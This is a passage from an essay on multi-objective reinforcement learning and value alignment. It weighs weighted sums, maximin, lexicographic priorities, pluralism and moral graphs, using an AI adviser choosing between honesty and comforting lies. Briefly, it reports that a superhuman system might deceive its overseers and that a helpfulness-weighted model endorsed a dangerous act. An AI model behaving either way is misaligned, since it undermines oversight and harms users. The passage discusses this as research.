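What maximin recommends now depends on when the designer applies it. Let G be the vector of totals from one run of a policy, E the average over many runs, and u the rule that turns a vector into a number. The designer can maximise either of these:

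- u(E[G]), the *scalarised expected return*, which averages the vectors first and then applies the rule;
- E[u(G)], the *expected scalarised return*, which applies the rule to each run and then averages the results.

If each family counts as one run, the coin toss scores 5 by the first method and 0 by the second, while B scores 4 by both. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has a similar example, in which one policy averages 50% more than another on both objectives but gets a combined score of zero in every run.

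When policies are scored by their average results and random policies are available, the coin toss dominates B, so B is no longer on the front. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) note in *It's a matter of timescale* that random mixtures of policies fill the gaps in the front. The standard complaint that weighted sums miss policies in the front's dents therefore matters mainly when random policies are ruled out or when each run matters in itself. A weighted sum still can't rank the coin toss above both A and C. At equal weights, for example, all three total 5.

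Sometimes a designer should want that preference. When the two patients have equal claims to one dose, giving it to Ann produces average results of (1, 0), giving it to Ben produces (0, 1), and tossing a coin produces (0.5, 0.5). Maximin applied to these averages makes the coin toss the only best policy, which no Markov reward could do. Maximin also breaks the independence axiom, since it rates the two sure outcomes equally and a gamble between them higher. It can therefore represent a kind of fairness that expected utility over the same outcomes can't. But it is the wrong method for honesty, because a family that the adviser deceives gains nothing from having had an even chance of the truth, unlike a patient who loses a fair toss for the dose, for whom the chance was worth something.

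Scoring each run separately may still be too lenient. Suppose a run covers two conversations with the same family. Following A in one and C in the other totals (10, 10), while following B in both totals (8, 8), so maximin selects a cruel truth in one conversation and a lie in the other. The designer can prevent this by applying the rule at every step and then adding up the results. Mertens and colleagues give an example of where each method fits. Scoring the average across runs suits a company that processes thousands of videos, scoring each run suits a patient who will have a treatment only once, and scoring each step suits car crashes, where the harm depends on the force of the particular impact. The designer has to choose between these methods when the rule is non-linear, but not when it is a weighted sum, because all three then have the same best policy.

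Their experiment shows how much the choice can matter. Three workers share three tasks for 30 days. The tasks give basic toxic doses of 70, 25 and 10, which the workers' skill reduces by 75, 60 or 20 per cent, with some random variation. Each worker's score drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as exposure passes a limit of 25 for a day or 400 for a month, and the total is the sum of the workers' scores.

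- Scoring each month led to a rota that kept all three workers near the monthly limit, but sometimes broke the daily one.
- Scoring the average month rotated the two most skilled workers and sacrificed the least skilled.
- Scoring each day kept workers on the tasks that suited their skill.
- Combining all three methods sacrificed the least skilled worker even more. This worker mostly did the most toxic task, at a typical dose of 56 a day.

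The experiment used three random seeds and is only a proof of concept, but the arithmetic helps to explain the sacrifice. Three workers at the monthly limit score 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total. Two workers well below it and one far above it score almost 2 in total. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the employer needs more staff or better protection. A decent employer would see that quickly, but the system can't choose to hire anyone.

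Non-linear rules also make learning harder. Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which calculates a policy's value from the next reward plus the value of everything after it. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that the equation does not hold when a non-linear rule applies to a whole run. The agent then needs to keep a running total of the reward for each objective in its state, much as it needed a record of promises.

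### Priorities with a tolerance

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give algorithms that learn to follow a strict, or "lexicographic", priority order. In the simplest one, the agent learns a separate estimate, for each reward, of how well each action will turn out. To choose an action, it does the following:

1. Start with every available action.
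2. Find the highest estimate for honesty, and keep only the actions within a tolerance τ of it.
3. Among those, find the highest estimate for kindness, and again keep only the actions within τ of it.
4. Continue through any other rewards, then pick at random from what is left.

The agent sometimes ignores these steps and acts at random to keep trying everything, but it does this less and less often. It updates all its estimates after every action.

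How tactful the adviser is depends on the tolerance. Suppose it chooses among the original three answers and each conversation is a single decision. With a tolerance of 0.5, only the blunt truth remains after step 2. With a tolerance of 1.5, the gentle truth also remains, and the adviser picks it because it is kinder. With a tolerance of 8, all three answers remain after every step, and the adviser picks one at random.

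Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a policy that respects the strict order if the agent keeps trying every action and the tolerance τ is smaller than the smallest gap between any two actions' true values. The smallest gap here is one point, so the theorem covers only the blunt adviser. For larger tolerances, they prove only that in the long run the total honesty score falls short of the best possible by at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With a tolerance of 1.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, that is 15 points out of 90, which would allow some lies, although the adviser with this tolerance tells none.

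Another family of algorithms, suited to neural networks, improves kindness as long as honesty stays within the tolerance of the level already reached. Each training update uses a weighted sum of the two objectives, but the algorithm adjusts the weights during training, raising the weight on honesty when honesty falls. So training can use a weighted sum even when no fixed exchange rate between kindness and honesty describes the goal.

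Skalse and colleagues tested their algorithms on tasks with a reward for performance and a penalty for unsafe behaviour, giving safety priority. They ran each algorithm ten times in each environment. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the algorithms learned fairly safe policies, and one earned about as much reward as standard algorithms that ignore safety. In a grid with dangerous squares, the same algorithm was the safest of all but earned no reward. At a busy road junction, where the car got 10 points for arriving and lost 1 for each collision, no algorithm had noticeably fewer collisions than a car driven at random, though they learned to reach the destination more often.

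The paper describes the result at the junction as failing gracefully, since the agent improves on its second objective when the first is too hard. This is dangerous when the first objective is an ethical priority. An adviser that couldn't learn to be honest would instead become as comforting as possible. A driver who can't avoid collisions should stop driving. The priority order ranks policies correctly, but it doesn't specify when the agent is too incompetent to act.

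### Soft maximin

Thresholds cause their own trouble. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, report that agents with a safety threshold sometimes stop doing anything useful when they run too high a risk of crossing it. They propose smooth functions that protect the lowest score without ignoring the others. Their most successful one, SFELLA, transforms each objective's score x and adds up the results:

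f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0

f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

Under SFELLA, a one-point gain counts for more when the score is low. Raising a score from 9 to 10 adds about 0.1, raising it from 0 to 1 adds about 0.7, and raising it from −3 to −2 adds about 12.7. The exchange rate therefore changes, much as it does for the hungry animal. Among the three policies for distressing cases, B totals 3.2, while A and C each total 2.4, so SFELLA also selects B.

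SFELLA handles the public statement after the hospital fire very well. With enough readers, the lie's kindness could outweigh any fixed weight on honesty, but under SFELLA its advantage in kindness cannot exceed ln(8/7), or about 0.13, however many people read it. The truth's advantage in honesty is ln 9 − ln 2, or about 1.5, so SFELLA always scores the truth higher.

But the function needs a meaningful zero. The blunt truth totals 3.7 and the comforting lie 2.9, a gap of 0.8. If the designer moves zero to the middle of the ten-point scale by subtracting 5 from every score, the gap becomes about 47. That would change how much risk of lying the adviser accepts to avoid being blunt. A weighted sum would be unaffected, because subtracting 5 from every score leaves the gap between two sums unchanged. The designer must therefore decide whether a lie counts as a small amount of honesty or a serious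 lack of it.

In simple grid worlds, SFELLA learned faster than an earlier threshold method on three of four tasks and performed equally well after learning. Smith and colleagues suggest that balancing several measures may stop an agent from exploiting the flaws in any one of them, but they leave testing this to future work. They don't claim that their results make it safe to model human preferences this way.

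### Language models with several objectives

Recent work applies these ideas to fine-tuning, the further training that adjusts a language model's behaviour. Most of this work uses objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

Multi-objective methods most often aim to produce a model whose trade-offs people can adjust. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train one model that takes the desired trade-off in its prompt, so users don't need a separate model for each preference. Their method, MAESTRO, also chooses which trade-offs to train on, because a fixed mix leaves the hard ones undertrained. On two sets of safety-related data and a summarisation task, with up to three objectives, they report the best Pareto front on most tasks and the least training compute of the methods they compared. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) varies the weights on two objectives from (0.1,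 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1) and reports that answers become steadily more detailed as the weight on helpfulness rises. It also tests harmlessness, humour and helpfulness together.

Other methods change how training handles conflict between objectives. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, 2026) point out that a weighted sum of training errors may miss adjustments that would improve every objective at once. Their method looks for such adjustments while respecting the user's weights, and they report better trade-offs than earlier methods on Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) treats helpfulness and harmlessness as having no natural common score, so it maximises one objective and sets a minimum for each of the others. Its 1.3-billion-parameter models dominated the comparison models.

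These results are average scores from automatic graders, and, as in the coin-toss example, averages can hide whether any single answer meets all the objectives. *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest* (2025) measures honesty by multiplying the share of answers that are truthful by the share that are informative. If half of a model's answers are true but uninformative and the other half are informative but false, the model scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent, although no answer is both truthful and informative. A second model, with a fifth of its answers both truthful and informative and the rest neither, scores only 4 per cent. Counting the answers that are both would rank the second model higher.

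Adjustable trade-offs risk letting users choose unsafe behaviour. *FIRM* (2025) fine-tunes a model that has already had safety training. In one example, the version that favours harmlessness gives a safe answer and suggests contacting the police, while the version that favours helpfulness endorses a dangerous act with some caveats. Even if the helpful extreme is on the Pareto front, that does not justify offering it to users.

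### Who lists the objectives and picks the rule?

Non-linear rules remove fixed exchange rates, and separate scores show where the objectives conflict, but the designer must still decide which objectives to list. If nobody lists respect, a disrespectful policy can be on the Pareto front, and the scores will not show that it is disrespectful. Adding objectives can also do harm. Suppose the comforting lie scores 6 for kindness, so that the gentle truth dominates it. If the designer adds conciseness, which *FIRM* uses as its third objective, the lie may return to the front because it is shorter.

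Someone must then choose the rule. Skalse and Abate describe a rule that judges a policy by its *best* score, which would put A and C above B. They also give smooth versions of this rule, of maximin and of thresholds, partly to show how many rules are possible. *Reconsidering Conflict and Cooperation* observes that choosing a rule is a decision with conflicting objectives, and that people often skip this decision and apply whichever rule they already know. The right rule for a virtuous person may vary from case to case. She might divide an hour between two patients, in line with maximin, but refuse to mix truth and lies in an answer.

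Any rule that always selects one policy ranks that policy above the others. Maximin and SFELLA both turn a vector into a single number, so they are forms of scalarisation too. When the rule applies to each run, a designer can go back to a single reward. Mertens and colleagues cite a 2023 construction by Xin-Qiang Cai and colleagues that enlarges the state and produces an ordinary reward with the same best policy. A utility function over whole histories can therefore represent anything that scoring each run can. The advantage of scoring each run is that people can read the rule and argue about it.

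### Choosing from the front after training

Vamplew and colleagues reasonably reply that nobody needs to fix the rule in advance. The engineers who build a system are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers, and may not be responsible for how people use it. Priorities also change. So the system should learn a set of policies that covers the possible trade-offs, and the people responsible for its use should choose one after seeing the options. They then review the results at regular intervals and after incidents. If they dislike the trade-off, they choose another policy without retraining. If the system predicted results badly, it trains further, and if they discover a missing objective, they redesign the system.

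Seeing the trade-offs is better than choosing weights blindly. If hospital managers can see that a little less bluntness allows much more kindness, but that a little more kindness beyond that point removes nearly all the honesty, they can choose to have the truth told gently without using a formula. They may also find the choice hard and say so. The system as a whole, including the people, does not need a fixed ranking.

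The managers still choose one policy for thousands of families, whereas practical judgement concerns the family in front of the adviser. Vamplew and colleagues partly address this by proposing that a system detect when it is unsure which trade-off people would want, and then ask someone or shut down safely. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the parrot flies straight into the machinery, the system must act at once and report what it did for review. But a system can also be confidently wrong. The adviser might treat an estranged son like any other relative and fail to detect that his question was unusual.

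Researchers are also building tools to help people explore a front. In *ParetoChat* (2026), a person describes what they want to a language model, which finds matching solutions. The researchers simulate this person with another language model that has a hidden preference function. A tool gives a single score for each solution to the simulated person, which has to find the highest-scoring one. This can test how well the interface finds the favourite of someone who already has a utility function, but not how well it serves the people with the most to gain from looking at a front, whose priorities are unsettled or change when they see the options.

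Separate scores provide some evidence about a system's reasons. A single reward can show only that the chosen action had the highest expected total. Separate scores can show that the gentle truth gave up one point of honesty for four of kindness, and what the adviser would have said under another rule. After a bad answer, investigators could check whether the scores, the rule or the list of objectives was at fault. However, Vamplew and colleagues admit that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow.

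The explanation would still differ from an honest person's, because it would include 8 points of kindness in favour of the lie. To exclude those points only when the daughter wants the facts, the designer would still need something like Dietrich and List's relevance function.

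## What do pluralist approaches to alignment add?

Someone has to list an adviser's objectives and pick the rule that combines them, and hospital managers, nurses and families may disagree about both. Alignment researchers often discuss such disagreement under the heading of pluralism, but the word covers three different problems:

- **Many people.** Some families want every detail of a relative's last hours, and others want hardly any.
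- **Many theories.** A manager may be unsure whether lying is wrong in itself or only because of its results.
- **Many values in one person.** A nurse with settled convictions still cares about both honesty and kindness.

The virtue-ethical objection to weighted objectives concerns the many values a single person holds. Suppose the hospital served only one family, and everyone there accepted Hursthouse's theory without doubt. The adviser would still have to see what the grieving daughter was asking and what would be kind to her. Conversely, a system could represent every family's views accurately and still treat each person's values as a weighted sum.

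### Many people with different values

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a language model to represent disagreement. Suppose a son asks the adviser whether to tell his frail mother that she is dying.

- *Overton pluralism* means presenting every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The adviser might set out the case for telling her now and the case for waiting until she asks.
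- *Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. If the son asks what his family's religion would recommend, the adviser answers from within that religion.
- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a particular population would. If 60 per cent of people would tell the mother, the adviser recommends telling her in 60 per cent of conversations.

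Distributional pluralism would be a strange way to advise the son, because his advice would depend on chance. Sorensen and colleagues propose it mainly for modelling a population, for example to test a survey before sending it to people. They warn that Overton pluralism can create a false balance between strong and weak views, and that steering a model towards a broadly defined group can produce stereotypes.

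In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the Overton window models cover. They gave 1,208 people, chosen to resemble the US population, three each of 60 contested questions. For each question, participants wrote their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on other people's statements. The researchers grouped participants by their votes and counted a model as covering a group's viewpoint if the group rated its answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. A model's score is the average share of viewpoints it covered.

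The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean covering every viewpoint. Combining the best coverage from all eight reached only 0.69. When the score gives more weight to viewpoints that more people hold, the average rises to 0.48, but a model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52. The eight models date from 2024 and 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about newer ones. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) has since described a way to train even a small model to cover several views on its own.

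A high score isn't always desirable. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that adding a perspective always improves this score, although it may lower another group's approval and makes the answer longer and harder to read. The score may also undervalue practical judgement. A wise adviser might begin by asking the son what his mother has said she wants to know. That may be the best reply, but it would presumably score close to zero because it covers none of the viewpoints.

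*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with the claims that people made in real discussions, and reports that models cover the range of views less well once a user reveals a belief. This result bears more directly on character, because an honest adviser wouldn't drop the case for telling the mother just because the son had said he was against it.

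Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose testing steerable pluralism by comparing the model's answers with evidence of what the group in question thinks. Steering succeeds if it brings the answers closer to that evidence than they were without it, so showing that the answers change is not enough. Tests should also include questions on which groups hardly differ. If the model's answers differ much between groups on those questions, it is relying on stereotypes.

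A model may give the right answers without having adopted the perspective behind them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models follow the decision policies of particular organisations. In one domain, models were about equally accurate in their final answers, even though some matched the organisation's decision process much more closely than others. This is a practical parallel to Dietrich and List's theorem that theories with different reasons can agree on every verdict.

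Distributional tests can also mislead by hiding errors about particular groups. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, an option is favoured by 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another group of the same size. A model that swaps the two groups' views still gets the overall figure of 50 per cent exactly right. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence, some of it from their own experiments, that standard alignment training may make models less distributionally pluralistic.

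These methods can help a hospital serve families who disagree. They also allow for more than one right answer, as Hursthouse does. But working out what the son needs to hear takes a different skill from listing what various people would say to him.

### Many moral theories

A designer may also be unsure which moral theory is true. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by Ecoffet and Lehman, takes up this problem for learning agents. One way to combine theories is by expected value. The designer gives each theory a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and then calculates as for expected utility, with theories in place of outcomes:

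EV(a) = Σ c(T) × V(a, T)

where c(T) is the credence in theory T and V(a, T) is the value of act a according to T. Suppose the designer has a credence of 0.55 in a theory on which only people's welfare matters, and 0.45 in a theory on which lying is wrong. The scores are invented.

| Option | Welfare theory | Duty theory | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt truth | 2 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Gentle truth | 6 | 10 | 7.8 |
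| Comforting lie | 8 | 0 | 4.4 |

The gentle truth wins, although the designer thinks the welfare theory is more likely to be true. But the score of 10 is an assumption. The duty theory forbids the lie and permits both truthful answers, which gives only a ranking, while expected value needs cardinal scores, where the size of the gaps matters. The duty theory gives no reason to choose 10 over 2, yet if the designer had written 2, the lie would have won by 4.4 to 4.2.

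Even if a theory gives cardinal scores, its unit may be unrelated to another theory's. Wedgwood's virtue ethics can measure how much less just one act is than another, but it doesn't give us a way to convert points of injustice into points of welfare. Hursthouse's theory doesn't even measure how far an act falls short of what a virtuous person would do.

Voting needs only each theory's ranking of the options. In the simplest version, each theory's votes are proportional to its credence and all go to its top-ranked option. The welfare theory has 55 per cent of the votes, so its top option always wins and the adviser lies. This method ignores the wide support for the gentle truth, which ranks second on the welfare theory and joint first on the duty theory.

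A points system does better. Each option gets a point for every option it beats and half a point for every tie, and the designer multiplies the points by the credences. The gentle truth gets 1.225, the lie 1.1 and the blunt truth 0.675. But the result depends on which other options are on the list. If we add another lie, slightly less comforting than the original, the original lie gets 1.875 and the gentle truth 1.675, so the adviser would now tell the original lie.

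The designer could instead give each theory a fixed number of votes across many decisions, concentrated on those that matter most by its standards. This avoids comparing one theory's units with another's. However, each theory must still include a way to tell important decisions from minor ones, so a bare list of permitted and forbidden acts isn't enough.

These methods are useful to a designer who doubts that virtue ethics is true, but they don't help much with the objection that virtue ethicists raise. If each theory supplies its own reward, combining them by expected value is just a weighted sum whose weights represent belief instead of importance. Someone also has to work out what virtue ethics recommends in each case before it can be one of the theories.

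### What preferences leave out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticises what it calls the "preferentist" approach, which holds that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality consists in satisfying preferences, and that AI systems should follow the preferences of one or more people. It argues that preferences miss the "thick" content of values. A thick concept, such as cruelty or tact, both describes and evaluates, whereas a thin one, such as goodness, only evaluates. For example, calling an answer tactful praises it and describes how it treats the listener.

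A nurse's preference for telling the truth gently doesn't show whether tact is her reason. Similarly, in *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe two people whose preferences look identical because both put their careers before their relationships, though one does so out of ambition and the other because of social pressure.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning a system with norms for its role instead of with preferences, and having everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those norms. For the hospital, this means asking what a good adviser to bereaved relatives does. Managers, nurses and families might agree that such an adviser should be truthful, discreet and patient even if they disagreed about ethics in general.

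This comes closer to virtue ethics than satisfying preferences does, since being good at a role involves something like character. But norms still need interpreting. For example, "Answer relatives' questions truthfully" doesn't settle whether a relative who says "just tell me he was all right" is asking a question. The proposal changes the standard the adviser should meet but doesn't explain how the adviser can recognise what that standard requires in a particular conversation.

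### Values as what people attend to

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) try to record more of what a person recognises. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they begin by defining values as criteria for choosing that aren't merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may look for one that is open and that is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion expresses a value, because it concerns something the person cherishes.

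They define a value more precisely as a set of things that someone attends to together when making a certain kind of choice, where attending to them is part of living well. A "values card" lists these things under a title. The word "honesty" can therefore stand for several values. One of the paper's example cards lists doubts about the speaker's own claims. Another lists phrasings that could mislead and openings for the other person to speak. A third is about whether the speaker's words feel true to her. A weighted sum with a single honesty score would merge all three.

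The cards become a "moral graph", a network in which arrows point from less wise values to wiser ones. Klingefjord and colleagues build it as follows:

1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks a participant how ChatGPT should answer a difficult question. If the participant replies with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks about choices the participant has made, or about people they admire, and what they or those people paid attention to.
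2. The chatbot drafts a values card, which the participant can correct. The system merges cards that describe the same value.
3. GPT-4 writes short stories in which someone moves from one value to another in a particular context. Other participants say whether this person became wiser.
4. If a majority say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context.
5. PageRank, an algorithm originally designed for ranking web pages, finds the winning values. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that itself has strong support.

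PageRank works like asking everyone to recommend the best person they know for a job, then asking those people the same question. Someone few people know directly can still rank first.

A value counts as wiser than another in a context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against other values. Asked about a ten-year-old who refused to do his homework, participants judged igniting a child's curiosity wiser than instilling discipline, because it served the same purpose better. They didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, since choosing between those would be a change of focus. The arrows, like Wang's sets of utility functions, can leave some values unranked.

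The trial involved 500 people who represented the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions, about a Christian girl considering an abortion, the boy and his homework, or the weapons that rioters used on January 6. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent of participants produced a card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle.

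About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought their value had a fair position in the graph. An appendix describes the second figure as the share who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, which is a stronger claim. The process also scored higher on questions about legitimacy than two comparison exercises, each with 300 people, in which participants voted on one another's statements.

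A transcript in the paper gives some reason for caution. One participant began by calling abortion murder and ended with a card called "Religious Adherence", which told ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in this way would violate the participant's faith. The chatbot replied that the card would guide only ChatGPT's conversations with that participant, although the study was meant to find values for a model that everyone would use. The participant then accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians", a condition the card didn't contain. At least in this case, the card made the participant's view look easier for others to share than it was.

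### Does agreement show wisdom?

A majority can be wrong about which values are wise. If most people in a town think it is kind to tell bereaved families comforting lies, the town's moral graph may rank that value highest. Aristotle thought practical wisdom took long experience to develop, and a majority of strangers probably could not identify it reliably from a short story.

Klingefjord and colleagues give three partial answers. They define wisdom by particular improvements, so one value can be wiser than another without a final theory of what is good. They also reject averaging values or choosing the most popular ones, which they say would select "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". Finally, they offer some evidence that the graph identifies the values of people with relevant experience. In 60 conversations about the abortion question, participants said they had had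 or considered an abortion. They most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22 per cent of those conversations. As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly when they counted direct votes.

The definition is good, but the trial didn't really test it. The definition concerns someone who has learned to choose by a new value and finds that she no longer needs the old one. Participants instead judged a fictional person who had made this change, in a story that GPT-4 wrote to make it look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a persuasive story might sway people and that the model could bias the results.

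The result about experience is more encouraging, because nobody had told the system whose experience was relevant. But it concerns one value in one scenario, and people who have faced a decision didn't necessarily make it wisely. PageRank can amplify shared mistakes as well as rare insights.

The 89 per cent is therefore better evidence of legitimacy than of wisdom. Legitimacy matters for a system that millions of people use, because they have a claim to a say in how it treats them. A hospital could reasonably prefer values its patients accept to values a philosopher says are wiser, but it shouldn't treat the patients' acceptance as proof that the adviser judges well.

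### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues treat the moral graph as one example of a broader programme, which they call "thick models of value". They criticise preferences for the reasons above, and also criticise writing values as plain text, as designers do in a constitution, a written statement of values and principles for a model. Suppose the designers write that the model should be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts. The constitution doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or integrity, so nobody can predict which the model will choose.

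A thick model restricts what can count as a value without deciding which values are right, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence. Edelman and colleagues describe four kinds of restriction:

- A value must have a certain subject or format. It might have to list what someone attends to, which would exclude slogans.
- It must be connected to real situations or practices, such as a moral problem that someone has faced.
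- It must pass some basic test of fitness. Honesty might qualify because it is useful to many people in many circumstances.
- It must be a demonstrable improvement on another value, for example by correcting an omission.

The last restriction can deal with conflicts that a weighted sum would settle by trading one value for another at a fixed rate. When honesty conflicts with tact, someone may find a more comprehensive value, such as respect for the listener, that explains when each should come first. Hursthouse treats the hurtful truth similarly. An adviser guided by respect might see that either misleading the daughter or being blunt with her would fail her.

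Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They say it is an open question whether values recorded this way can reliably guide an AI agent's behaviour. Klingefjord and colleagues also did not train a model on the moral graph, leaving that for later work. The main evidence so far is about how people respond to the descriptions, not how a system uses them.

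### Where the judgement happens

An adviser that uses a moral graph illustrates what these descriptions contribute. In a demonstration by Klingefjord and colleagues, GPT-4 identifies the context of each message, retrieves a suitable values card, reasons about which items on it apply, and writes a reply. Suppose the adviser's card for bereaved relatives lists "signs of what the person already suspects" and "details that would show her father was cared for". When the daughter asks whether he was in pain, the adviser uses the card to look for these things. The false comfort of a lie is not on the card, and leaving it out comes closer to silencing it than giving it a low weight would.

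The card doesn't define what counts as a sign of suspicion. If the daughter has asked twice about the last nurse on duty, she may suspect neglect or she may want to thank the nurse. The adviser also has to choose the right card. "Advising someone in distress" and "answering a factual question" both fit her message, and the cards for those contexts may lead to different replies. The language model makes these judgements, which the graph doesn't supply.

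The moral graph is therefore a better description of what people with good judgement look for, but it doesn't represent the ability to find it. Much the same is true of Dietrich and List's relevance function, although a values card is easier for ordinary people to read and correct. In the trial, participants were about as likely to endorse cards from a different scenario (38.3 per cent of the time) as cards from their own (38.2 per cent). This suggests that people find the cards widely applicable, but doesn't show that a model would apply them well in new situations.

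Descriptions can still help someone acquire judgement. A trainee nurse learns more from being told to notice whether a relative keeps returning to the same question than from being told to "be kind". She then has to sit with a few families before she can tell a question about the nurse from a question about neglect. Researchers could test whether a model benefits in the same way by training one model on values cards and another on scores for the same conversations, then comparing how the two handle families unlike any in the training data.

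## If practical judgement cannot be written as rules, can it be learned?

A nurse who has learned to look for signs of suspicion still has to judge whether this daughter's questions are one. McDowell argued that no set of rules could do that for her. If he is right, nobody can program practical judgement into a machine by writing rules. But training might still work. People recognise their friends' faces without being able to state a rule, and neural networks have learned to do the same from examples.

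### McDowell's argument

The argument in "Virtue and Reason" goes roughly like this:

1. A kind person reliably gets things right in one situation after another, so her kindness is a sort of knowledge.
2. If rules could capture that knowledge, anyone could work out her verdicts by applying the rules to a plain description of each situation, without sharing her concerns.
3. However carefully someone draws up the rules, a case will come along in which applying them mechanically strikes the kind person as wrong. She hasn't changed her mind. The rules never fully captured it.
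4. So no finite set of rules captures what she knows.

One objection is that knowledge has to be consistent, and that consistency means following a rule, even an unstated one. McDowell answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 996, 998, 1000 and then 1004, 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Any explanation of the rule can also be misunderstood, so stating the rule can't by itself ensure that he continues correctly. The rest of us agree about how to continue because we share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. McDowell thinks that if even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, it is unfair to demand a formula for kindness. There is a real pattern in what a kind person does, but only someone who shares her outlook can see how it continues.

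The third step appeals to experience, and it is the one a defender of rules should dispute. Suppose the hospital's rule is to answer relatives truthfully, but a patient has asked the staff not to tell his daughter about his illness. The hospital adds an exception for information that patients want kept secret. Then the staff learn that the illness is hereditary and treatable, so the exception needs its own exception. Most people who have written rules for a living will find this familiar. But the exceptions may eventually run out, and McDowell doesn't prove that they never do.

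The arithmetic example also proves less than it seems to. Adding 2 has a formula, so a pocket calculator can do it correctly indefinitely without sharing anybody's outlook. The pupil's case shows that someone can be told a rule and still not understand it. That removes an objection to knowledge without rules, but it isn't evidence that kindness is such knowledge.

### Reasons that depend on other reasons

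The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a related view called particularism, on which moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles. He supports it mainly with holism about reasons, the view that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one situation may count for nothing, or even count against it, in another. If Tom has borrowed a book from Mary, that is normally a reason for him to give it back to her. But if he discovers that she stole it from the library, he has no reason at all to return it to her, rather than a reason that is outweighed by a stronger one to take it to the library. Reasons for belief work the same way. The fact that something looks red is normally a reason to think it is red, but not for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red.

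Holism alone doesn't rule out principles. Dietrich and List's relevance function lets a property matter in one context and not in another, but a theorist can still write that function down. The particularist must also claim that no manageable description covers all the ways features affect one another.

There is some reason to think practical judgement cannot be written as rules. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) uses a salad bar to introduce the theory of hard computing problems. Scoring each ingredient separately and taking all the high scorers is quick, but it can combine ingredients that taste bad together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. Scoring every combination avoids that mistake, but 30 ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and imagining one a second would take about 34 years. If moral features interact as tastes do, 30 of them also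 make more than a billion combinations to judge. Nobody has a separate rule for each one or has experienced more than a tiny fraction of them.

### Must there be a pattern to learn?

The size of that number also creates a difficulty for particularists, which Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). A child learns the word "cruel" from a few dozen examples and then applies it to acts unlike any of them, and other people understand her. If cruel acts had nothing in common except the word, the examples would not help her judge the next case. So there must be a pattern in the ordinary facts about who did what to whom, and a principle could in theory state that pattern, however complicated it is.

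One particularist answer is that cruel acts have cruelty in common, and that people learn to see it. But if one act is cruel and another isn't, they must also differ in some other way, such as whether the victim could make the act stop. People who see cruelty are presumably responding to differences like that one, so this answer still doesn't explain what they have learned from the examples.

A more modest answer is that some function connects the ordinary facts with the judgements, but that this function is not a principle. People state principles, teach them and appeal to them to justify their judgements, and they could do none of this with a function that has millions of interacting terms. This seems to be the better answer, though neural networks learn functions of this kind, so it still gives an engineer most of what she wants.

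### What a network learns from examples

A language model judges a case by turning the text into numbers, combining them using billions of weights adjusted in training, and producing an answer one word at a time. Because every step is a calculation, the program and weights are, in one sense, an exact rule for the model's judgements. But nobody derived those judgements from a stated moral principle, and a person could not learn to be kinder by reading the weights.

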